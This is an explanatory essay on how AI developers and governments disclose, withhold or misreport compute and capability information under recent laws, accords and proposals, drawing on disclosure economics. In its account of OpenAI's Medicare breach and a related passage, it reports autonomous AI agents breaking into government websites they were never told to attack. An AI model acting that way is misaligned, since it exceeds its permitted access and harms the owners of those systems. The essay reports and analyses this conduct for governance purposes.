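# Withholding and Verifying Information in AI Compute and Capability Agreements

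## What AI developers agree to disclose, and to whom

In an AI disclosure agreement, companies, governments or both agree to report how much computing power they have, what they do with it or what their models can do. The agreement may be binding or voluntary, and the reports may go to the other parties, to an auditor or to the public. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws requiring disclosure, six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents.

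AI agreements raise problems similar to those of arms control. A party can withhold information to get something in exchange, or file a false report, and outsiders may be able to see little of the work inside a data center. How much these problems matter depends on what the parties have promised to report, and most have promised little that anyone could count.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI models, counted in operations, chips or chip-hours. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and developers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and a different quantity.)

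A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. The developer feeds the model text, images or practice tasks and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the output gets better. Inference is running a finished model, either for customers or inside the company. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

There are two ways to work out the size of a training run. From the hardware side, the total is

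C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p the peak operations per second of each chip, u the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the chip that serves as the common yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. So 25,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak do 10¹⁹ operations a second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under twelve days and 10²⁶ in about 116.

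Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself, usually as six operations per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two of those operations are for the pass that makes a prediction, and four are for the pass that corrects the parameters. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware calculation relies on purchase and power records, while the model calculation relies on the model's design, so an inspector who has both can compare the results.

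Lawmakers began counting compute for fairly practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it. Chips are physical goods that leave records such as invoices and power bills, and few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. To make its most advanced chips, TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. There are also few buyers, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses tens of thousands of chips for months. Data and research ideas, the other ingredients of a model, have no such bottleneck, and anyone can copy them without a supplier noticing.

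Training FLOP measures a model's capabilities only indirectly. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so the models just under a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it use more compute on each answer, which training FLOP doesn't include.

This is why capability evaluations attract interest. An evaluator gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and scores the results. The score depends on elicitation, the effort made to get the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator made too little effort, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

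### What a developer can report, and who receives it

An inventory gives the number of chips a party has, preferably in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would do the same work. A report on use gives the shares of that compute that go to research, customers, safety work and other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a regular, audited version called verified compute allocation disclosure. A capability report gives the results of evaluations.

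A disclosure under any of these headings can be accurate and still leave the others unknown. A company with a million H100-equivalents may use nearly all of them to serve customers, and a company with a modest inventory may have an unusually good model. The headings also overlap. When a developer runs a finished model to write practice problems for its successor, the work is inference by definition, but its purpose is to improve the next model. An agreement about use needs a rule for such work, because otherwise each company will pick the heading that suits it.

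It also matters who receives the report. Rivals read whatever a company publishes, and exchanging figures with them privately raises antitrust problems. A government can receive a figure in confidence and punish the company if it is false. An auditor can inspect the underlying records and report only a judgment, which protects secrets but leaves everyone else relying on the auditor's access and honesty. The company may also withhold the auditor's evidence from others. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, considered most informative in its November findings on the company.

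In an agreement between states, there are fewer parties to disclose to, because the other government is the rival and the United States and China share no auditor.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. The Illinois law is SB 315. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws.

| Law | Who falls under it | Compute figure owed | Capability report owed | Maximum penalty |
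|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Yes, to regulators | Yes, to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No | Yes, in summary, to the public and the state | $1 million per violation |
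| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | The same compute and revenue lines as California | No | Yes, in summary, to the public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring real disclosure of compute. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must document the computational resources used in training and give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission still learns that the model meets the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, document the results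 and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The figures stay confidential, so rivals and the public do not see them. The Act does not require providers to list their chips, and compute used for inference does not count toward the threshold.

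In California and New York, a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers are covered, but they don't have to disclose how much compute they used. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York.

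Neither statute requires state officials to rerun developers' tests. California relies on whistleblower protections and on the attorney general, who can sue over a materially false statement. New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

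Each developer calculates for itself whether its training compute reaches the threshold at which the law applies, and a model trained largely on a bigger model's outputs may need far fewer operations and fall below it. The document the state receives also need not be the one that governs the company's decisions. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as proof that a developer will make one submission for the law and another "for real". That reading is harsher than the fact requires, since a company may have good reasons to keep its legal commitments narrower than its internal ones.

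The United States briefly had a broader federal scheme. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests. Anyone who owned a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak, also had to report its location and total power to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* "defunct". PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that Trump signed an order in June 2026 that includes a voluntary review of frontier models before their release.

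### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

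The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the wording of the accord's four layers. Each company commits to controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they do, and a board committee receives reports from both.

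No layer contains a compute figure. The company monitors its models' capabilities itself, and the auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended. An auditor could give a company a clean report without learning how many chips it owns or stating how capable its best model is. The report goes to the board, and no layer provides for sharing it with a government, a rival or the public.

The Accord also does not specify a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they set those standards, six companies can each hire a different auditor with a different method, and readers would have no way to compare the findings.

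CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates. (The list of companies at that meeting includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list.) By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, saying only that each company "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January to review compliance.

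The December dates are deadlines for setting up an apparatus. It should be easy to establish whether the companies met them by checking whether an auditor has a contract. The dates add nothing to the Accord on what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the companies' boards will hear about it.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The case for the channel is that one government may need to assure the other that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. Autonomous AI agents from OpenAI had already hacked into websites that nobody told them to attack, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how a government would give that assurance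 if something similar hit sensitive infrastructure in China or America. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports his question and a more skeptical one from the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel.

Nobody had answered Wu in public by the eve of the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but the public statements did not include who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government can share its testing methods without revealing how any particular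 model scored.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the results of the trip as a set of agreements to keep talking.

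The most definite outcome concerns weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. So the two governments are not required to give each other compute or capability figures, and no third party checks anything. An incident alert would disclose some information, but only after the event, and only if the sender decided that there had been an incident.

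### Amodei's proposals and OpenAI's replies

The most detailed proposals for going further come from Dario Amodei, who has a stake in the outcome as chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow capability growth enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

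Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifiability. This is plausible, because an evaluator who works in the building can follow training as it happens, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Amodei wants the evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi finds that neither company has fully kept the promise, since both have let evaluators in but withhold full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

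The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and turned from voluntary steps to legislation. It set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an investor newsletter, describes what they would involve. Developers would assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, as well as when they sell it. They would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. States could still go further than any federal law.

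In his September essay, Amodei suggested two ways to pace frontier AI development: limiting the compute that goes into capabilities research, or barring models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the threshold, Parekh writes, because it rewards a company for making its models safer, while a compute cap only slows the company down. That seems right about incentives, but the choice also affects disclosure. Compute use leaves purchase records and power bills, whereas a capability measurement depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to prefer a less demanding test, which is presumably why Amodei wants an agency or a licensed outsider to run it.

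The speed limit calls for another kind of report. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help develop later ones, though the model may do safety work in the meantime. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. These figures come from Freedom Bunker, a hostile account of the essay. Checking compliance would require the date the model was finished and a record of what the company's staff and software used it for afterward, rather than a compute total or a test score. By Amodei's estimate, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the wait would use up a large part of any company's lead, and being vague by a few weeks about when training ended would be worth a lot of money.

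Critics objected to other parts of the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, called the regulator its single point of failure, arguing that Amodei thinks a lot about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Others suspected that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted the law to make competitors wait, since the company had just announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Neither objection shows that the disclosures would be useless, but the suspicion about motives is a reason not to accept a developer's own account of its restraint as evidence.

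OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed along with the company. It accepts the general direction, that there should be limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people and that developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after they have shown sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, a problem central to any disclosure agreement. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which the company says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The two companies differ over enforcement. Amodei wants a role for Congress and an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI, in Parekh's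 reading, specifies no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

OpenAI does offer a number. It regards perplexity as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations, and it has promised to publish its progress on that measure over time despite the competitive sensitivity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, it is

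perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among eight tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive because it is continuous and doesn't require a judge to grade the answers.

A model's perplexity depends on the passage used to measure it. A model that saw the passage in training will predict it too well, and figures from models that split text into tokens differently are not comparable without a correction. A perplexity threshold would therefore need a common text that no developer had trained on, held by someone other than the developers. Developers currently compute the figures they publish. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's concession that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

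## Withholding, concealing and misreporting: what silence tells the other side

A developer that promises to publish its own perplexity figures, as OpenAI has, still decides when to publish them and what to leave out. Sometimes an omission reveals that the figures are bad, because only a company with bad figures would withhold them. Often, though, it has an innocent explanation that outsiders can't rule out. In the early 1980s, economists worked out most of what distinguishes these two cases.

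### Definitions and hard cases

Withholding is not handing over information that the other side knows or suspects one has, as when a company refuses to give a regulator its chip count. Concealment is hiding that the information, or the activity it describes, exists, as when a company keeps a whole data center off its books. Misreporting is handing over false or misleading information. These categories can overlap, since a company that reports 50,000 chips when it has 80,000 is both misreporting its inventory and concealing 30,000 chips.

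The difference between withholding and concealing information depends on whether the other side knows it exists. A regulator has to know that a figure exists before they can demand it, or assume the worst if it doesn't arrive.

Late reports are hard to classify, as OpenAI's dealings with Australia show. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, using an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found the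 email the next day. On 1 September, before OpenAI reported the breach, Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

Until August OpenAI was, by its own account, unaware of the breach, and a party can't withhold what it doesn't know. The month after that is harder. It doesn't fit the definition of withholding, because nobody in Canberra suspected that OpenAI had anything to report. OpenAI attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, and some checking was reasonable. But a company can say that it is investigating before it has finished. Concealment by omission seems the right name for that month, though this doesn't establish that anyone meant to hide the breach. (Altman himself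 may not have known about it when he met Marles.)

The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. This is a good test for an agreement to adopt, because a report can fail on any one of these points even if every sentence in it is true. The government caused some of the later delay. The prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September, and the day before, the agency's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. For several days, both parties to the disclosure knew about the breach but the public didn't.

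A selective report can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose a developer runs forty evaluations and publishes the ten with the most reassuring results. It is withholding the other thirty if it says that the ten are a selection, but it is misleading readers if it presents the ten as the results of its testing, because they will assume that the results are complete. Economists are usually more lenient about what counts as truthful. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, counts a seller as truthful if he says that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. The buyers in his model are suspicious enough not to be misled by this. The parties to an AI agreement may not be, so the agreement should require each report to state whether it is complete.

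A company that cites trade secrets when it refuses to disclose information is withholding that information rather than concealing it, since it admits that the information exists. The reason it gives, such as the explanation that SB 53 requires for a redaction, is a separate claim that may be false. If a company calls a figure secret after sharing it freely with outsiders, it is withholding the figure and misreporting its reason.

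### The unravelling argument

Grossman argues that even a seller with no competitors can't mislead buyers by saying nothing if they can later check his claims. In his example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, because the buyer can count them afterward. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport it.

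Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs as follows.

1. The company has the figure, and its readers know that it does.
2. Readers can check any figure that the company discloses, so lying is useless.
3. Disclosure costs the company nothing.
4. The company wants readers to think well of it, and everyone agrees which figures are good.
5. When the company is silent, readers ask themselves why.
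6. Therefore every company discloses except the one with the worst figure, and readers infer the worst from silence.

Suppose there are ten companies, and the first spends 10 percent of its compute on capabilities research, the next 20 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. Readers prefer low shares. They can't tell the silent companies apart, so they judge each one by the average of all the silent ones. A company discloses if its share is below that average, and stays silent if the two are equal.

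| Round | Silent at the start | Their average | Companies that now disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 100% | 55% | 10% to 50% |
| 2 | 60% to 100% | 80% | 60% and 70% |
| 3 | 80%, 90% and 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% and 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | None |

Each time the better companies leave the silent group, its average gets worse, and the next company has a reason to speak. In the end, only the 100 percent company stays silent, and readers know exactly what it is. The rounds just illustrate the logic, since Grossman's buyers go through the whole chain of reasoning at once. His argument therefore also works with a single seller, which makes it relevant to two governments negotiating with each other.

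Milgrom points out how strong the second premise has to be. In his model, the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He then considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favorable items, as many as the buyer can handle, and the buyer assumes that each omitted item is no better than the least favorable one reported. Readers can sensibly make the same assumption about a developer that ran forty evaluations and published ten scores, if they know there were forty.

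### Costly disclosure

Companies withhold a lot of information, contrary to what the basic argument implies. One reason is that disclosure has a downside. Suppose it harms each of the ten companies as much as a 10-point increase in its share would, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. A company then discloses only if its share plus 10 is below the average share of the silent companies.

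That average again starts at 55 percent, so the companies at 10 to 40 percent disclose. The rest average 75 percent, so the 50 and 60 percent companies disclose too. The average then rises to 85 percent, and the 70 percent company discloses. The remaining three, at 80, 90 and 100 percent, average 90. If the 80 percent company disclosed, it would be no better off than it is now, when readers take it for 90 percent, so it stays silent and the process stops. The 100 percent company gains most from this, since readers now think it 10 points better than it is.

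The same thing happens with any number of companies. If their shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and disclosure costs c points, the company on the borderline has a share t for which speaking and silence come out equal:

t + c = (t + 100) / 2, so t = 100 − 2c

If disclosure costs 10 points, companies above 80 percent stay silent. At 20 points the threshold falls to 60 percent, and at 50 points no company discloses. Robert Verrecchia proved the general result in 1983, that a higher fixed cost of disclosure leads to more silence. In 1990 he added that companies withhold less when their information is more precise. Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that this is because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. If this carries over to AI, a developer should find it harder to withhold a chip count, which is nearly exact, than a capability score.

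The owner of a trade secret can lose its whole value by disclosing it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, study an inventor who has to reveal an idea to get paid for it, although a buyer who has seen the idea may simply take it. The inventor may therefore stay silent even if the idea is very good. They propose having programs on tamper-proof hardware handle both the disclosure and the payment, which would make it less risky for the inventor to reveal the idea.

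Silence is even harder to interpret when disclosure harms some companies more than others. In the example, every company loses the same 10 points by disclosing, so readers can at least infer that the silent ones all have fairly bad figures. But a company with an unusually efficient training method may have both a good figure and the most to lose by explaining it. If readers can't estimate how much each company would lose, they can't tell whether a company is silent out of caution or because its figure is bad.

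### Doubt about whether the information exists

Companies also withhold information that wouldn't harm the business if disclosed, such as earnings forecasts. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. The more influential one is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent.

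Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that there are now two companies at every share, one that has sorted its compute by use and one that never has. A company with no figures can't disclose any, and can't prove that it has none. Readers first assume that a silent company is at the average of 55 percent, so the companies that have figures of 10 to 50 percent publish them. The fifteen that are still silent average about 63 percent, so the 60 percent company with figures publishes too. The remaining fourteen average about 64 percent, and the process stops there, because the companies that know they are at 70 percent or more would only look worse by disclosing. Since readers can't tell which silent companies have figures, they take a company that uses all its compute for capabilities research for one that uses 64 percent, which protects it far more than a 10-point cost of disclosure did.

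Bad news from elsewhere can remove the doubt. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considered what happens when investors learn something bad independently. A manager who had been silent may then disclose that things aren't as bad as people fear, which also reveals that he had been withholding information. More recently, *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) showed in a model that public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that it would replace their disclosures. Even a wrong outside estimate of how many chips a company has might therefore be useful, because a company with fewer chips than the estimate has a reason to correct it, though the correction only helps if others can check it.

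In the Medicare case, Australia had no reason to treat OpenAI's silence as a sign that something had happened. It received no report from OpenAI for the month after 12 August, but it also received none from companies whose agents had never touched an Australian system.

### Claims nobody can check

Now suppose nobody can verify the shares. The company at 100 percent can announce 10 percent as easily as the company at 10 percent can, so readers learn nothing from either announcement. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when it is free to make and impossible to verify.

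Cheap talk can still convey information if the two sides partly want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the better-informed side then reports only a range, and that the ranges can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem stands.) Suppose a regulator wants to estimate a company's share correctly, while the company wants the estimate to be 10 points too low but no lower, because supervision that is much too light would hurt it as well. Exact figures would be useless here, because a company at 50 percent would report 40, the regulator would add 10 to every report, and the company would then lower its figure further.

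A rough statement can still be credible. If the possible shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the company can say either "70 or less" or "more than 70", and the regulator takes the middle of the range, 35 or 85. A company at exactly 70 wants the regulator to believe 60, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no reason to prefer one statement. Companies below 70 prefer to give the low range and companies above it the high one, so both statements are honest. If the company wants the estimate only 2 points too low, it can credibly report up to five different ranges. If it wants the estimate 25 or more points too low, the regulator can learn nothing from what it says.

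Most AI disclosures fall between cases where people can withhold information but not lie and cases where they can lie without consequence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this middle ground, where people can lie but lose something by doing so. A developer that risks a lawsuit under SB 53 for a false statement is in this position. The wording of a disclosure also affects whether it can be verified. Grossman notes that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is hard to verify because it doesn't say what "best" means. A developer's statement that its safeguards are strong is hard to verify for the same reason.

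Grossman's remedy for sellers who can't prove their quality is a warranty against something the buyer can observe. A buyer can't inspect the construction of a car but will notice when it breaks down. A seller who offers less than full cover invites the same suspicion as one who stays silent. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for any system its agents break into. But this warranty is worth little to a victim who doesn't know about the break-in. The operators of the Medicare portal did not report the break-in in June, and learned of it only from OpenAI's email in September. Also, no company could pay out on a large enough disaster.

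### Governments that bluff

A further difficulty between governments is that each may have reasons to look stronger than it is and reasons to look weaker. Fearon (1995) begins *Rationalist Explanations for War* with the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war is costly and there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. State A knows that it would win 60 percent of the time. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

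But if B believes that A would win only 30 percent of the time, B expects 60 from fighting and will concede at most 40. A won't take less than 50, so there is no deal. A could tell B its real chances, but a weaker state would say the same thing to get better terms. A could prove its claim by showing B its weapons and plans, but B might then prepare against them. So private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, can produce a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Fearon's other main explanation is that states may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to states racing toward superintelligence, treats this commitment problem as the larger danger.

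Fearon's argument also undermines the premise that everyone agrees which news is bad. A government that says nothing about its best model may be hiding a weak one, to avoid looking vulnerable, or a strong one, to avoid provoking its rival. The rival can't tell which, and if it assumes as a precaution that the model is strong, it may race to catch up with an advantage that doesn't exist. Companies have a milder version of this problem, since devoting a large share of compute to capabilities research may please investors but worry regulators.

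### When to draw conclusions from an AI developer's silence

The same silence can be informative to one party and nearly useless to another. If a provider ignores a request from the European AI Office for its training compute, the office has good grounds for suspicion, because it knows the figure exists and can check it, and confidentiality reduces the harm to the provider from disclosing it. A newspaper should conclude very little from the same refusal, because a published figure would reach every rival and no reader could check it.

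A company's silence about how it divides compute between uses currently reveals almost nothing, because a company that devotes a low share to capabilities research has no convincing way to show it. Audited reports would change that. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could then credibly demonstrate what percentage goes to AI research and development. Once a few had done so, refusing an audit would look suspicious. A refusal still wouldn't prove that the company's share was the worst possible, because disclosure has drawbacks and the company might be withholding a good figure to get something in return.

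Silence is least informative about incidents, because outsiders seldom know there is anything to ask about. An agreement could require a monthly report, even when nothing has happened, signed by someone who has checked. A company hiding an incident would then have to either miss a deadline, which everyone would notice, or falsely report that there had been no incident. The second option would expose it to penalties for a false statement. In the Medicare case, that option would have required OpenAI to give Australia a false report in August.

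## How withheld information puts pressure on a counterpart

A party uses withholding as leverage when it keeps back information the other side wants and offers to release it in exchange for a concession. For example, a developer might stop sending a regulator its compute figures and promise to resume once the regulator drops a proposed rule. A company that refuses to publish the same figures because rivals would read them isn't using leverage. It isn't asking for a concession, so offering one on another issue wouldn't change its decision.

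Some parties withhold information only to protect their bargaining position. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the informed party does better if the other side doesn't learn what it knows. An employer who learns the lowest wage a worker would accept can offer exactly that. Similarly, a developer that tells a government how cheaply it could comply with a safety rule should expect a stricter rule. By staying silent, the developer protects its position but puts no pressure on the government.

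### Blackmail, sanctions and cheating

A blackmailer threatens to reveal information the victim wants kept secret, whereas a party using withholding as leverage refuses to share information its counterpart wants. The same information can be used either way. Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a government's network. If the developer threatens to publish the flaw unless it gets a contract, that is blackmail. If it refuses to tell the government where the flaw is until it gets the contract, it is using withholding as leverage, though many people would find this just as objectionable. Blackmailers lose their leverage once they reveal the information, but a party that withholds information can keep up the pressure by continuing to withhold it.

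Sanctions cut off something useful in itself, such as chips, loans or food. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives an example from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended on those supplies, and the threat worked. Truman could have stopped the supplies again a month later if he had needed to, because an army uses them up, whereas a report can't be withheld again once the other side has read it.

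Refusing access to a model is hard to classify because a model is both a tool and a source of evidence. A bank that can't get a model good at finding software flaws lacks a way to fix its systems, so refusing the bank resembles a sanction. Refusing a regulator is closer to withholding information, because the regulator needs access to learn what the model can do.

A party that withholds information to win a concession has to announce what it is withholding and why, while a cheater hides a violation and hopes nobody asks about it. But a cheater can pose as a bargainer by demanding a concession the other side will never grant, then blaming the other side for the missing reports. One test is to ask the party to deposit its records under seal with someone neutral while talks continue. An honest bargainer loses little by agreeing, but a cheater would have to deposit either evidence against itself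 or a forgery.

### Deterring and compelling

Schelling calls a threat meant to stop someone from acting "deterrence", and he coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act. "If you pass this rule, we will stop reporting" is a deterrent threat, while "We have stopped reporting, and will resume when you repeal the rule" is a compellent one.

A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because it is carried out only if the other side acts. To compel, a party usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives in. Schelling concludes that the party inflicting the punishment must be able to tolerate it for as long as it takes to work. He also concludes that the punishment needs a deadline, because without one the other side can keep putting off compliance.

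Withholding compute reports puts pressure on a counterpart slowly, as a blockade does. Schelling observes that a blockade does little on the first day and not much more on the second, so it is unlikely to provoke a violent response and leaves the next decision to the other side. But the other side may never reach a day when it has to decide. A party that withholds compute reports is therefore better off tying its demand to a date when the other side needs the reports, such as a vote on a new rule.

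Compellent demands also tend to be vague. A demand to "cooperate" is harder to understand than a demand to "do nothing" because it could mean almost anything. For example, a developer that withholds its figures until a regulator treats it fairly hasn't told the regulator what to do.

### Five conditions for leverage

Withholding gives a party leverage only if:

1. The other side values the information.
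2. It can't get the information elsewhere.
3. It believes that release will follow the concession.
4. Withholding costs the withholder less than the concession is worth.
5. The other side doesn't treat the silence as a violation.

Information is valuable to a government if it could change what the government does. If officials intend to cap training compute whatever the companies report, they lose little when the reports stop. The people who want the information must also have some influence over the concession the developer wants. A cybersecurity agency may badly want a developer's test results, but another department that doesn't need those results may control the rule the developer wants to change.

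An imperfect substitute can still reduce the pressure. A government that wants to know whether AI can break into its banks can learn a good deal from a rival company's model of similar strength. It learns much less about the particular model it asked for, so a substitute is more useful to an official preparing defenses than to one checking a declaration.

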